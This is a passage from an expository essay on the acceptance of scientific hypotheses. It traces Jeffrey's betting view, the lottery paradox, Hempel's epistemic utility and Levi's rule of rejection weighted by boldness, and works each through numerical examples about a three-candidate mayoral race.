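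Jeffrey thought that acting under uncertainty was more like betting. People often describe it instead as a jump from high probability to certainty, as if a parent must accept that a vaccine is safe before having a child vaccinated. Suppose that a skater at Lake Carnegie in Princeton gives the ice a 0.8 probability of holding, and values an afternoon's skating at 1 and a soaking at −1. Trying the ice has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so she should try it. Although she will either fall in or not, she can try the ice without accepting that it will hold, and she may well bring a rope in case it doesn't.

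With high enough stakes, a person can even act on a hypothesis that she thinks is almost certainly false. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates defends inquiry although he isn't sure that it can lead to knowledge. Jeffrey gave knowledge a utility of 1,000 and calculated that inquiry would be rational even if its probability of success were only 0.001. If wasted effort has a utility of −1, the expected utility of inquiry is (0.001 × 1,000) − (0.999 × 1) = 0.001, which is just above zero.

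Jeffrey listed several difficulties with his own proposal. It requires a satisfactory theory of how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence, which nobody had. Some statisticians avoided assigning probabilities to hypotheses by choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Hempel's example, this rule also favours rejecting the tablets, because the worst result is −60 for rejecting and −1,000 for accepting. Jeffrey thought the rule might suit some decisions, but that as a general policy it treats nature as an opponent who always does what will hurt the experimenter most. He also admitted that his proposal did not resemble science as people know it. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without adding how probable they are.

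Rudner had answered the proposal three years before Jeffrey made it, arguing that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.75 has accepted the hypothesis that its probability is 0.75. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses of that kind either. This is a fair reply for private opinion, since having a credence does not involve accepting anything, but it is harder to see how an adviser can give a minister a probability without asserting anything. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, relying partly on the difference between private and public decisions.

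In 1981, Hempel added that someone who only calculates probabilities must still accept the test results she calculates them from. He had gone further in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962), where he objected that if scientists accepted only what they directly observe, scientific knowledge would consist of observation reports and a formula for calculating probabilities from them. But scientists use theories to organise their observations, and sometimes to decide which observations to trust. They also cannot test an advanced hypothesis without taking others for granted, as an astronomer relies on optics whenever she uses a telescope. Hempel thought these objections serious, though he did not claim to have settled the dispute.

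### The lottery paradox

For those who do accept hypotheses, the simplest rule is to accept every statement whose probability is above some threshold. This rule conflicts with two conditions that Hempel placed on rational acceptance in 1962. A person must accept whatever follows logically from the statements she accepts, and those statements must be consistent with one another.

The American philosopher Henry Kyburg described the conflict, now known as the lottery paradox, in 1961. Suppose a lottery has three tickets with equal chances, and exactly one will win. Someone accepts every statement with a probability above one half. "Ticket 1 loses" has a probability of 2/3, so she accepts it, and she accepts "ticket 2 loses" and "ticket 3 loses" for the same reason. But she also knows that one of the three wins, so the three statements she has accepted cannot all be true.

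A higher threshold does not help, because a larger lottery produces the same contradiction. If the threshold is 0.99, each ticket in a fair lottery with 101 tickets and one winner has a probability above 0.99 of losing. For any threshold t below 1, a lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets produces the contradiction. A threshold of exactly 1 would avoid it, but hardly any scientific hypothesis would qualify.

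Hempel had written about such conflicts in *Inductive Inconsistencies*, a paper dated 1960, and in 1962 he gave examples that did not involve lotteries. Ten flips of a fair coin can produce 1,024 sequences of heads and tails. For each sequence, the statement that the flips will not produce it has a probability above 0.999. Together, the 1,024 statements imply that the ten flips will produce no sequence.

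His other example came from physics. Radon has a half-life of 3.82 days, so about 2.5 milligrams of an initial 10 will be left after 7.64 days. The amount left is practically certain to be between 2 and 3 milligrams. But a physicist can divide this range into intervals so small that the amount has a probability above 0.999999 of lying outside any given one. If she accepts, for every interval, that the amount lies outside it, she has ruled out the whole range from 2 to 3 milligrams.

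The voter in the mayoral race can also end up accepting inconsistent claims. A threshold of one half causes no contradiction with her original credences, because everything she accepts is compatible with Dunn's victory. Suppose that new polls change her credences to 0.4 for Dunn, 0.35 for Ortiz and 0.25 for Reed. "Dunn loses" now has a probability of 0.6, "Ortiz loses" has 0.65 and "Reed loses" has 0.75, so she accepts that all three lose.

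Kyburg kept the threshold and gave up the requirement that someone who accepts two statements must also accept their conjunction. The ticket holder may then accept each "this ticket loses" without accepting that they all lose. This avoids the explicit contradiction, but she can no longer rely on what follows from several accepted statements together, which is much of the point of accepting statements. Jeffrey avoided the paradox by accepting nothing. Hempel wanted to keep both acceptance and logical inference, so he needed a different kind of rule.

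### Hempel's epistemic utility

Hempel agreed with Rudner that acceptance depends on values, but he thought Rudner had chosen the wrong ones. Selling tablets is a practical action, with consequences for health, income and reputation. Adding a hypothesis to the body of scientific knowledge is also an action, but its purpose is to increase knowledge. Hempel called its value for that purpose epistemic utility. A scientist who accepts hypotheses therefore makes value judgments, though not moral ones. Her values affect which hypotheses she accepts but do not become part of their content. Hempel noted in 1981 that Kepler's laws of planetary motion, for example, imply no value judgments.

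Hempel excluded practical utilities from the decision to accept a hypothesis because they could favour an extremely improbable one if the reward for being right were large enough. In such a case, he wrote in 1962, it is rational to act as if the hypothesis were true, but not to believe it.

Hempel wrote K for the set of statements that scientists accept at a given time. They can add a statement to K directly, by observing that it is true, or infer it from statements already in K. Hempel's rule concerns statements that K supports but does not prove. A scientist considering such a hypothesis, h, can accept it, reject it by accepting its negation, or suspend judgment.

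Since a hypothesis h may partly repeat what K already contains, Hempel had to isolate the part that is new. Let k be a sentence that sums up K. The content that h and k share is expressed by "h or k", the strongest statement that follows from h and also from k. The hypothesis is equivalent to the conjunction of "h or k" and "h or not-k". These two statements share no content, because they cannot both be false. Hempel therefore took "h or not-k" as the part of h that goes beyond K.

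Suppose the voter has already accepted that Reed loses, so k is "Dunn or Ortiz wins". She is now considering "Dunn wins". The new part is "Dunn wins, or neither Dunn nor Ortiz wins", which amounts to "Dunn or Reed wins". This rules out only Ortiz, as it should, since the voter had already ruled out Reed.

To say how much is new, Hempel used a content measure m, a number from 0 to 1 that adds up for statements with no common content, as Carnap and Bar-Hillel's cont does. If the measure is cont, the amount of new content equals their cont of h relative to k, because "h or not-k" means the same as "if k then h". (Hempel's letters can mislead here. Carnap and Bar-Hillel used m for a probability, while his m is an amount of content. His c is the probability of h given K, not a cost of error.)

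Write m for the content of "h or not-k". Hempel proposed that accepting h has an epistemic utility of m if h is true and −m if h is false, and that leaving h in suspense has a utility of 0. The expected utility of accepting h is then

c × m − (1 − c) × m = m(2c − 1).

Rejecting h adds the new part of its negation, "not-h or not-k". If the content of that statement is m′, the expected utility of rejecting is

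(1 − c) × m′ − c × m′ = m′(1 − 2c).

When c is above 1/2, accepting has positive expected utility and rejecting has negative expected utility, so the scientist should accept. When c is below 1/2, she should reject. When c is 1/2, all three options have an expected utility of 0, and she may choose any of them.

### Why content drops out

Although Hempel's calculation includes content, someone deciding about a single hypothesis should accept it if its probability c is above one half, whatever its content m. This is because m multiplies both the gain from being right and the loss from being wrong. It affects the size of the expected utility, but only c determines whether that utility is positive or negative. With c = 0.51, accepting a hypothesis has an expected utility of 0.018 if m = 0.9 and 0.0002 if m = 0.01. Both are higher than the utility of suspending judgment, which is zero.

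A larger penalty for errors would raise the threshold, as it did when all truths counted equally, but the threshold would still not depend on a hypothesis's content. If a false hypothesis lost three times as much as a true one gained, the score would be m(4c − 3), and every hypothesis would need a probability above 3/4 to be accepted.

A fixed loss would give a different result. Suppose accepting a true hypothesis gains m, while accepting any false one loses 0.5. A hypothesis with m = 0.5 then needs a probability above 1/2, but one with m = 0.1 needs a probability above 5/6, because accepting it would gain less for the same possible loss. Hempel assumed instead that a false statement does more harm the more content it has. This assumption has some merit, since a detailed falsehood can mislead people about more things than a vague one.

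Hempel himself wrote in 1962 that the rule was "far too liberal" for pure science. Under it, scientists would have to add every hypothesis to their body of knowledge as soon as it was slightly more likely to be true than false.

### Choosing between rivals

Content does matter when someone has to choose one of several hypotheses. Suppose that one has c = 0.9 and m = 0.1, and another has c = 0.6 and m = 0.5. The scores are

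0.1 × (2 × 0.9 − 1) = 0.08

0.5 × (2 × 0.6 − 1) = 0.10.

The second hypothesis is much less probable, but it has enough additional content to make it the better one to accept. Considered alone, each would pass the test of one half. Hempel described acceptance in this comparative way in 1981, writing that an acceptable hypothesis must have a higher expected epistemic value than any rival under consideration.

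Suppose the voter compares all eight propositions about the winner, using her original credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. She measures content by giving each candidate a weight of 1/3, and so far she has accepted only that exactly one of them will win.

| Strongest proposition accepted | c | m | m(2c − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn or Ortiz wins | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.267 |
| Dunn wins | 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.133 |
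| Dunn or Reed wins | 0.7 | 1/3 | 0.133 |
| Dunn, Ortiz or Reed wins | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ortiz or Reed wins | 0.4 | 1/3 | −0.067 |
| Ortiz wins | 0.3 | 2/3 | −0.267 |
| Reed wins | 0.1 | 2/3 | −0.533 |
| Dunn wins and Dunn does not win | 0 | 1 | −1 |

She should accept that Reed loses and suspend judgment between Dunn and Ortiz. If Reed's chance stays at 0.1, Dunn's chance has to rise above 0.7 before "Dunn wins" becomes the best choice. This is more cautious than a threshold of one half, which would have her accept that Dunn wins.

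The result depends on measuring content separately from probability. Hempel's formula allows this, because it works with any measure of content and any measure of probability. But suppose that the voter used a single logical probability for both, as Carnap and Bar-Hillel did. The new content of h is then proportional to 1 − c, so her ranking depends only on

(1 − c)(2c − 1).

This is highest when c is 3/4, so she should choose the proposition whose probability is closest to 3/4, regardless of its content. With her credences, "Dunn or Reed wins" scores 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, while "Dunn wins" and "Dunn or Ortiz wins" both score 0.08. She would therefore rule out Ortiz, who has a 30 percent chance, but not Reed, who has a 10 percent chance, which is unreasonable.

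Comparing rivals also changes what happens in the lottery. If the ticket holder must choose one proposition about the winner of the three-ticket lottery, the contradiction scores −1, so she will not accept that every ticket loses. But "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and "ticket 3 loses" all score 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.11, and accepting only that some ticket wins scores 0. The three best choices tie. If she picks one of them, she accepts that a certain ticket loses and suspends judgment about the other two, although her evidence treats all three alike. (Levi's rule, which he published in 1967, has a way of dealing with such ties.)

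The original rule, which judges one hypothesis at a time, does worse. Hempel recognised in 1981 that it brings back the lottery paradox, since every "this ticket loses" has a probability above one half. Updating K after each decision keeps the accepted hypotheses consistent, but makes them depend on the order in which they are considered. Suppose someone goes through a lottery of 1,000 tickets in order. She accepts that ticket 1 loses, because the probability is 0.999, and adds this to K. The probability that ticket 2 loses is now 998/999, so she accepts that too. She continues until she has accepted that the first 998 tickets lose, at which point the probability for the next ticket is one half and she stops. Before anyone draws a ticket, she has concluded that the winner is one of the last two, which had a probability of only 0.002 when she began. If she had started from the other end, she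 would have concluded that the winner was ticket 1 or ticket 2.

### Other aims of science

Hempel did not think these failures refuted the whole approach. In both papers he suspected that his epistemic utility was too narrow, because scientists want more than true and informative statements. In 1962 he proposed considering how a new hypothesis changes the simplicity of the whole system, and how well the system's theories account for its other statements, especially reports of observations. In 1981 he added the power to predict.

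By then Hempel doubted that anyone could define these aims precisely. He drew on Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, who had studied how scientists replace one major theory with another. Scientists prefer theories that cover many kinds of phenomena, for example, but kinds can be counted in different ways. Newton's theory covers falling bodies, pendulums, planets and comets. These could count as four kinds, as more if falling metal and falling wood are separate kinds, or as one because they all obey the same basic laws. Scientists also like a theory to fit with established theories in neighbouring fields. Critics of the idea that telepathy is a form of radiation object that radiation weakens with the square of the distance, whereas reported telepathic messages do not. The two claims do not strictly contradict each other, and Hempel saw no clear criterion for the looser kind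 of fit the critics had in mind. Scientists also disagree about how much weight each aim should get, and exact measures of the aims would not settle that.

If they did agree, though, adding simplicity to the score could make the rule even more liberal. A hypothesis with c = 0.4 and m = 0.5 scores −0.1. If its simplicity added 0.15, its total would be 0.05, which is higher than the 0.04 scored by a negation with a probability of 0.6 and a content of 0.2. A scientist would then accept a hypothesis that she thinks is probably false.

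One could instead subtract a fixed amount from the score of every addition to K, on the grounds that a longer list of accepted statements is less simple. In a lottery, a statement that rules out a fraction x of the tickets has content x and probability 1 − x, so it scores x(1 − 2x). This score peaks at 0.125, when x is 1/4. A penalty slightly above 0.125 would therefore keep out every statement of this kind, and with it the paradox. But it would also keep out a hypothesis with probability 0.99 and content 0.1, which scores only 0.098. This is a serious drawback, because much of what scientists learn is modest and nearly certain.

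Explanatory power looks more promising, because "ticket 2 loses" explains nothing, but scientists also accept predictions, which need not explain anything either. In Hempel's radon example, a physicist would want to accept that between 2 and 3 milligrams will be left, but not, for each tiny interval within that range, that the amount lies outside that interval. The same law supports all of these predictions, and none explains more than the others.

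The predictions differ in content. If equal parts of the range from 0 to 10 milligrams get equal weights, "between 2 and 3 milligrams" rules out nine tenths of the range and scores almost 0.9, while a statement that rules out one tiny interval scores almost 0. This difference doesn't affect which statements the physicist accepts if she judges each one separately, because all of them pass the threshold of one half. It matters only if she treats them as competing answers to the question of how much radon is left and accepts just one.

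## 1967–1980: Levi's rule for accepting answers to a question

In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), Isaac Levi treated acceptance as a choice between competing answers to one question. Like Hempel's scientist, Levi's inquirer starts with a body of accepted statements, K. She also has a question and a partition of complete answers to it, each consistent with K. For the voter in the mayoral race, the complete answers are "Dunn wins", "Ortiz wins" and "Reed wins".

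The voter can accept a complete answer, or accept a disjunction such as "Dunn or Ortiz wins" and suspend judgment between those two. Accepting "Dunn, Ortiz or Reed wins" adds nothing to K, so it amounts to suspending judgment altogether. Levi also counted the contradiction as an option, so the voter has the same eight options as under Hempel's comparative rule.

Five years earlier, Levi had allowed only complete answers and total suspension. Hempel had independently used the same short list, as Olsson (2006) notes in *Potential Answers*. The longer list lets an inquirer rule out one rival without choosing among the others. Olsson agrees that inquirers should have these options but objects to calling them all answers. Someone who asks what colour a liquid will turn has no answer yet if she learns only that it will be red or white. Olsson suggests that "red or white" answers the more modest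 question of what is the strongest conclusion her evidence allows. In 2004 Levi gave a good argument for including the options, whatever one calls them. He defended partial suspension by arguing that anyone who insists on a definite conclusion must show that suspending judgment would serve the inquiry less well.

### What an answer is worth

Levi's inquirer wants to avoid error and to gain valuable information. Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, combines the two aims in a weighted average. A measure M divides a total of 1 among the complete answers, and the M of a disjunction of complete answers is the sum of their M values. The informational value of accepting A is 1 − M(A), the combined M of the complete answers that A rules out.

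Let a be the weight on avoiding error, and 1 − a the weight on information. Accepting A then has a utility of

a + (1 − a)(1 − M(A)) if A is true,

(1 − a)(1 − M(A)) if A is false.

If Q(A) is the inquirer's credence in A, the expected epistemic utility of accepting it is

aQ(A) + (1 − a)(1 − M(A)).

Levi requires a to be at least one half, so that no error has a higher utility than a truth. The error with the highest utility is the contradiction, which has an M of 0 and so a utility of 1 − a. The truth with the lowest utility is total suspension, which has an M of 1 and so a utility of a. The first utility is no greater than the second only if a is at least one half.

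An error lowers the utility of accepting an answer by the same amount, a, whichever answer it is. Hempel had made the loss grow with the content of the false statement, and as a result content made no difference to decisions about a single hypothesis. Levi's fixed loss avoids this, but it makes a more informative error better than a less informative one. With a = 0.6 and an M of 1/3 for each candidate, a false "Dunn wins" has a utility of 0.27, while a false "Dunn or Ortiz wins" has a utility of 0.13. Someone who thinks that detailed falsehoods do more harm than vague ones has a reason to prefer Hempel's utilities.

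### Deriving the rule

The best option stays the best if one divides every expected utility by a and then subtracts the same number from each. Write q for (1 − a)/a. Dividing by a gives

Q(A) + q(1 − M(A)) = Q(A) + q − qM(A),

and subtracting q leaves

Q(A) − qM(A).

Since a lies between one half and 1, q lies between 0 and 1. Levi calls q the inquirer's boldness, because a higher q puts more weight on information. In 1967 he called it the "degree of caution", which implied the opposite, and he changed the name after a suggestion from Richard Jeffrey.

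Both Q and M add up over complete answers. The score of a disjunction is therefore the sum of Q(x) − qM(x) for every complete answer x that it leaves open. Leaving x open raises the total if this difference is positive and lowers it if the difference is negative. The inquirer gets the highest total if she keeps every answer with a positive difference and drops every answer with a negative one. So she should reject a complete answer x exactly when

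Q(x) < qM(x),

and accept the disjunction of the answers that remain.

If Q(x) equals qM(x), the inquirer gets the same score whether she keeps the answer x or drops it, and Levi tells her to keep it. When several options tie for the best score, she therefore accepts the weakest of them and suspends judgment among the answers that remain.

The rule never leads her into contradiction. The differences for all the complete answers add up to 1 − q, which is never negative, so at least one answer has a difference of zero or more, and she keeps it.

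The derivation works because rejecting a given answer adds the same informational value whichever other answers the voter rejects. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's cont has this property too, but inf does not. If she measured information by inf, rejecting Reed would add more after she had rejected Ortiz than before, so she could not judge each candidate separately.

### The voter's choice at three levels of boldness

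With credences of 0.6 for Dunn, 0.3 for Ortiz and 0.1 for Reed, and an M of 1/3 for each, the eight options have these values of Q(A) − qM(A):

| Strongest proposition accepted | q = 1 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn wins | **0.267** | 0.4 | 0.533 |
| Dunn or Ortiz wins | 0.233 | **0.5** | 0.767 |
| Dunn or Reed wins | 0.033 | 0.3 | 0.567 |
| Dunn, Ortiz or Reed wins | 0 | 0.4 | **0.8** |
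| Ortiz or Reed wins | −0.267 | 0 | 0.267 |
| Ortiz wins | −0.033 | 0.1 | 0.233 |
| Reed wins | −0.233 | −0.1 | 0.033 |
| Dunn wins and Dunn does not win | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 1, the voter rejects every candidate whose credence is below 1/3 and accepts that Dunn wins. At q = 0.6, the threshold is 0.2, so she rejects only Reed. At q = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.067, so she rejects no one and suspends judgment.

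If the voter had to choose between a complete answer and total suspension, "Dunn wins" would tie with suspension at q = 0.6, and at any higher q she would accept that Dunn wins. When she can also suspend judgment partially, she does not rule out Ortiz until q exceeds 0.9.

She can also work out how bold she would have to be to reject each candidate. Her boldness q must exceed Q(x)/M(x), so if this ratio is 1 or more, no permitted boldness is enough. She rejects Reed once q is above 0.3 and Ortiz once q is above 0.9, but never Dunn. Levi subtracts these thresholds from 1 to get a second kind of degree of belief, distinct from credence. "Reed loses" has a degree of 0.7 and "Ortiz loses" has 0.1. Their conjunction also has 0.1, because a conjunction always has the same degree as its least believed part.

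At a given boldness q, the voter accepts exactly the propositions whose degree is above 1 − q. A conjunction's degree is never lower than the lowest degree among its conjuncts, so she also accepts whatever follows from several of these propositions together. Accepting every proposition whose credence is above a threshold does not guarantee this. The economist George Shackle had proposed the same axioms for degrees of surprise in 1949, as Spohn points out in *Isaac Levi's Potentially Surprising Epistemological Picture*.

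Levi lets the inquirer apply the rule again to the remaining answers until she rejects nothing more. At q = 0.7, the voter first rejects only Reed. Her credences become 2/3 for Dunn and 1/3 for Ortiz, and each now has an M of 1/2. The bar is now 0.35, which is above 1/3, so she rejects Ortiz too. Rejecting both candidates in a single round would have required a boldness above 0.9.

### Accepting what is probably false

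Suppose the voter's credences are 0.4 for Dunn and 0.3 each for Ortiz and Reed. At q = 1 the bar is again 1/3, so she rejects Ortiz and Reed and accepts that Dunn wins, even though her credence that Dunn will lose is 0.6.

Levi defends such results by denying that probability measures how good an answer is to accept. If the voter chose the most probable option, she would again accept only that somebody wins. A threshold high enough to avoid the lottery paradox isn't much better for her, because she may then accept statements without accepting what follows from them. At a threshold of 0.68, for example, she accepts that Ortiz loses and that Reed loses, since each has a probability of 0.7, but not that Dunn wins. On Levi's view, someone who wants to answer a question must judge whole answers by how well they serve both of her aims, and a very bold inquirer has decided to run a large risk for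 the sake of information. If the voter dislikes the result, she can be less bold, and at any q up to 0.9 she suspends judgment.

Her boldness, q, also limits her risk of error. Each answer she rejects has a credence below q times its M, so their combined credence is below q times their combined M, and therefore below q. Whatever she accepts in one application of the rule then has a credence above 1 − q. A voter with a q of one half or less never accepts a claim more likely to be false than true.

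Levi's lower bound on a keeps an inquirer from contradicting herself, but it does not guarantee that what she accepts has a reasonable chance of being true. Suppose that q = 1 and that the voter is considering a race with 100 candidates and equal M. She gives one candidate a credence of 0.02 and divides the other 0.98 equally among the remaining 99. Each of the 99 then has a credence of just under 0.0099, which is below the rejection threshold of 0.01. She rejects all 99 and accepts that the first candidate will win, which is 98 percent likely to be false.

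### Why informational value has its own measure

In "Information and Inference", a paper of 1967, Levi separated the measure of content from the measure of probability, which Carnap and Bar-Hillel had based on a single m. If the voter used her credences as M, the score of A would be

Q(A) − qQ(A) = (1 − q)Q(A),

which is never negative. She would never reject anybody, however bold she was and however strong the polls.

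Levi lets M reflect whatever makes one complete answer more valuable than another for the inquiry, such as simplicity or explanatory power, and not only the number of answers a proposition excludes. A physicist who wants simple laws gives a simple hypothesis a low M, which raises the informational value of accepting it and makes it harder to reject. This does not make her more confident that it is true. Because the world is uniform in some respects and not in others, Levi sees no reason to expect simpler hypotheses to be more probable, though some philosophers have held that simplicity is a sign of truth.

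At q = 1 the score Q(A) − M(A) resembles a common measure of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, namely its probability after the evidence minus its probability before. But M is not an earlier credence. Suppose the voter began with a credence of 1/3 in each candidate, Reed then withdrew, and she now gives Dunn 2/3 and Ortiz 1/3. "Dunn wins" and "Ortiz loses" are now equivalent, so accepting one has the same effect as accepting the other. Yet the probability of the first has risen from 1/3 to 2/3, while that of the second has stayed at 2/3. Subtracting the earlier probability from the later one would therefore give them different scores, 1/3 and 0. Levi avoids this by defining M only over the answers that are still open.

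### Lotteries and the question one asks

In a fair lottery with n tickets and one winner, the credence that any given ticket will win is 1/n. If someone asks which ticket will win and considers all the complete answers equally informative, each answer also has an M of 1/n. She should reject a ticket as the winner only if 1/n is less than q/n, which would require her boldness, q, to be above 1. She therefore suspends judgment completely, however many tickets there are. At q = 1 all her options tie at 0, including the contradiction, and Levi's tie-breaking rule selects suspension. Under Hempel's comparative rule, by contrast, the holder of a ticket in a three-ticket lottery has equal reason to accept that any one of the tickets loses.

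She might instead ask whether ticket 1 will win. Olsson (2006), in *Levi and the Lottery*, follows another philosopher in calling this a Hamlet question ("to win or not to win"). If the two answers have an M of 1/2 each and there are 1,000 tickets, she rejects "ticket 1 wins" whenever 0.001 is less than q/2, which means whenever her boldness q is above 0.002. By the same reasoning, she can accept "ticket i loses" for every ticket i, each time as an answer to a different question. Together these answers contradict her knowledge that one ticket will win, which is the lottery paradox again.

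Levi's solution is to forbid pooling, which means accepting answers to several questions at the same time and adding them all to K. Olsson supports the ban and sees no advantage in pooling answers over settling each question as it comes up. An inquirer who updates her credences after each answer never reaches the contradiction. In Olsson's example, with a million tickets and a simple threshold of 0.99, she has to stop ruling out tickets when 99 remain.

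The ban prevents the contradiction, but which tickets remain depends on the order of the questions, as it did under Hempel's original rule. Where the answers are consistent, a ban on accepting them all at once doesn't help, because an inquirer can still accept them one at a time. Suppose that an engineer has to judge 1,000 bolts, each with an independent probability of 0.999 of being sound. With a boldness of only 0.01, she accepts that the first bolt is sound. This leaves her credences in the others unchanged, so she accepts that the second is sound, and continues to the last. She has now accepted that all 1,000 are sound, which had a probability of about 0.37. If she had asked the single question "Are all the bolts sound?", with an M of 1/2 for each answer, she would have suspended judgment.

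Olsson raises a different difficulty, about knowledge. Levi held that to know something is simply to believe it fully and be right. A ticket holder who has accepted that her ticket will lose must then think she knows it will, but few people would claim to know this before the draw. Olsson argues that requiring knowledge to be justified doesn't help, since Levi's theory gives her a justification. Olsson proposes instead that a person knows something only if her reasons would persuade any reasonable person in her position.

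### Certain but open to revision

Levi had changed his view of what it means to accept something by the time of *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). In the 1960s, as Olsson recounts, he believed that accepted statements remain fallible. He later said he had been "in a fog of confusion" about how this fitted with accepting them as true. By 1971 he had concluded that an inquirer should be certain of everything she accepts but still be prepared to give it up.

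Tamminga (2003) illustrates the combination in *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology* with an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A man says that he knows there is water in a gorge because he saw it flowing that morning. His friends will agree that he knew if they find water, but will say that he only believed it if they find the gorge dry, although his evidence was the same in both cases. He could be certain beforehand and still withdraw his claim if the gorge turned out to be dry.

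Once the voter accepts that Dunn wins, her credence in it becomes 1, and Ortiz's victory is no longer what Levi calls a serious possibility. Spohn cautions against reading this as a readiness to bet one's life. Accepted statements have probability 1 because they fix the range of possibilities among which a person divides her credence. But Levi also wanted people to use the same range of possibilities in practical decisions as in inquiry. Suppose someone offers the voter a ticket that pays $1,000 if Ortiz wins. She should value it at $300 while her credence in that result is 0.3, but at nothing once she accepts, at q = 1, that Dunn wins, even though the polls have not changed. A voter who expects to act on her conclusions therefore has good reason not to be very bold.

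Levi holds that she can have a reason to stop believing that Dunn wins even if she is certain of it. He traces the apparent puzzle to the assumption that an inquirer aims at the complete truth at the end of all inquiry. On that assumption, she would see giving up the belief as risking the permanent loss of a truth. Levi limits the aim of avoiding error to the next change of belief, and giving up beliefs without adding any introduces no error at that step. She may look further ahead when she judges which information is worth having, so she can give up some information now to reach a more informative set of beliefs later.

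Levi recognises two reasons for giving up accepted statements. One is that a person's beliefs have come to contradict each other. People acquire many of their beliefs without weighing answers, by following a standing policy of trusting their eyes or a source they consider reliable. Suppose that the voter has accepted that Dunn wins, and then hears on a radio station she trusts that Ortiz has won. Following her policy has given her contradictory beliefs, so she must give something up. She can stop trusting the station, give up her belief about Dunn and keep the report, or suspend judgment about both.

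She may also want to reconsider a hypothesis that she has ruled out. Suppose Dunn's own staff have begun applying for other jobs, which an Ortiz victory would explain but her present beliefs would not. She cannot weigh the hypothesis fairly while she is certain it is false, so she first has to give up that certainty. She can then apply the rejection rule to the reopened question.

Giving up beliefs cannot add a false one, so credence plays no part in deciding which to give up. The inquirer considers only informational value and tries to lose as little of it as possible. Suppose the voter has accepted that Dunn got the most votes and that whoever gets the most votes becomes mayor, and must now give up the conclusion that Dunn becomes mayor. She has to drop at least one of the two premises. If the rule about votes explains much else that she believes, she should keep it and drop the premise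 that Dunn got the most votes.

If both premises are equally valuable, the voter would have to choose arbitrarily which one to drop under the simple measure 1 − M, because dropping both loses more than dropping either. Levi therefore uses a modified measure, which he calls damped informational value. It assigns the same value to dropping both premises as to dropping either one, so she can suspend judgment about both. Levi had broken ties between answers in the same way.

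A person who minimises the loss may still be unable to undo it. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the best-known formal theory of belief revision in 1985. In their theory, someone who gives up a statement and then restores it gets back everything she believed before. Levi's counterexample, which Tamminga quotes, concerns a patient who tested positive for HIV, received a drug and later tested negative. A doctor who gives up the belief that the patient received the drug will also stop believing that the later test was negative. If she then learns that he did receive the drug, and knows that it works only for some patients, she has no reason to conclude that he was cured.

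### Who chooses the question, the measure and the boldness

Under Levi's rule, two people with the same evidence can reach different, even contradictory, conclusions if they ask different questions or have different values for M or q. For example, two voters might both have q = 1 and credences of 0.4 that Dunn wins and 0.3 for each of the other two candidates. One asks "Who will win?" and accepts that Dunn wins. The other asks "Will Dunn win?" and gives "yes" and "no" an M of 1/2 each. Since 0.4 is below 1/2, she rejects "yes" and accepts that Dunn loses.

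The two voters disagree because they differ over how much information there is in the news that Dunn has lost, not because they consider different numbers of answers. If the second voter gave "Dunn wins" an M of 1/3 and "Dunn loses" an M of 2/3, as the first voter does, she would reject "Dunn loses", because 0.6 is below 2/3. Similarly, in the lottery, someone who gives "ticket 1 wins" an M of 1/1,000 even when she asks about that ticket alone will reject nothing.

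Levi grants that acceptance is relative to a question. Olsson considers this harmless because people always inquire into something in particular, and he thinks a critic would have to show why anyone needs a notion of acceptance that doesn't depend on a question. This answer is reasonable for one inquirer with one question, but it gives the two voters no way to decide which of them to believe when they meet.

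M raises a harder problem, since it can reflect almost any interest. Levi includes "congeniality with some theological, ideological or political agenda" among the things that people may value in an answer. A supporter of Ortiz might have the original credences (0.6 for Dunn, 0.3 for Ortiz and 0.1 for Reed) but set M at 0.7 for Dunn, 0.1 for Ortiz and 0.2 for Reed. At q = 1 she rejects Dunn, because 0.6 is below 0.7, and Reed, because 0.1 is below 0.2. She accepts that Ortiz wins, although she thinks Dunn's victory twice as likely. Her wishes affect her conclusion through M, even though separating M from Q keeps them out of her credences. With a boldness as low as q = 0.2, anything she accepts in one application of the rule has a credence above 0.8, so no choice of M could lead her to accept that Ortiz wins.

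Levi's main reply is that demands for information differ between inquiries, so no single M could suit them all. Researchers in two programmes may address the same issue but want different things from an answer. An inquirer torn between simplicity and explanatory power can take a weighted average of two measures. If no average is acceptable to her, she should keep several measures and admit that she hasn't settled what she wants to know.

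The first of the two commentators on the mayoral race gives each candidate an M of 1/3, while the second gives Dunn and Ortiz 1/4 each and Reed 1/2. With credences of 0.6 for Dunn, 0.3 for Ortiz and 0.1 for Reed, and a boldness of q = 1, the first accepts that Dunn wins and the second accepts only that Reed loses. They could compromise by averaging their measures equally. Ortiz would then have an M of about 0.29, just below his credence of 0.3, so together they would accept only that Reed loses. At q = 0.6 they don't need a compromise, because each already accepts only that Reed loses.

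Tamminga objects that Levi never explains how to find the numbers. Levi assigns the choice of M to what he calls abductive logic, the part of inquiry in which people work out the possible answers to their question, but says little about the principles of that logic. He says that precision, simplicity and explanatory power contribute to informational value, but not whether this list is complete or how to measure and weigh the items on it. Tamminga concludes that Levi has replaced one missing number with a group of problems. Levi himself called the assumption that an inquirer has an exact M "excessively unrealistic".

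Levi answered such doubts by arguing that it would obstruct inquiry to assume from the outset that no objective standards exist. Tamminga questions which inquiry this would obstruct, since physicists and literary scholars manage without values for M and q. Levi's argument gives people a reason to keep looking for standards, but no reason to think they already have them. Hempel's doubt that anyone could define the aims of science precisely remains, but Levi's rule lets people who disagree calculate how much their disagreement matters. With the original credences and q = 1, the rule eliminates Ortiz if his M is above 0.3 and keeps him otherwise, so the two commentators need only argue about whether his M is above 0.3.

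## 1966–2008: Other formulas for weighing probability against content

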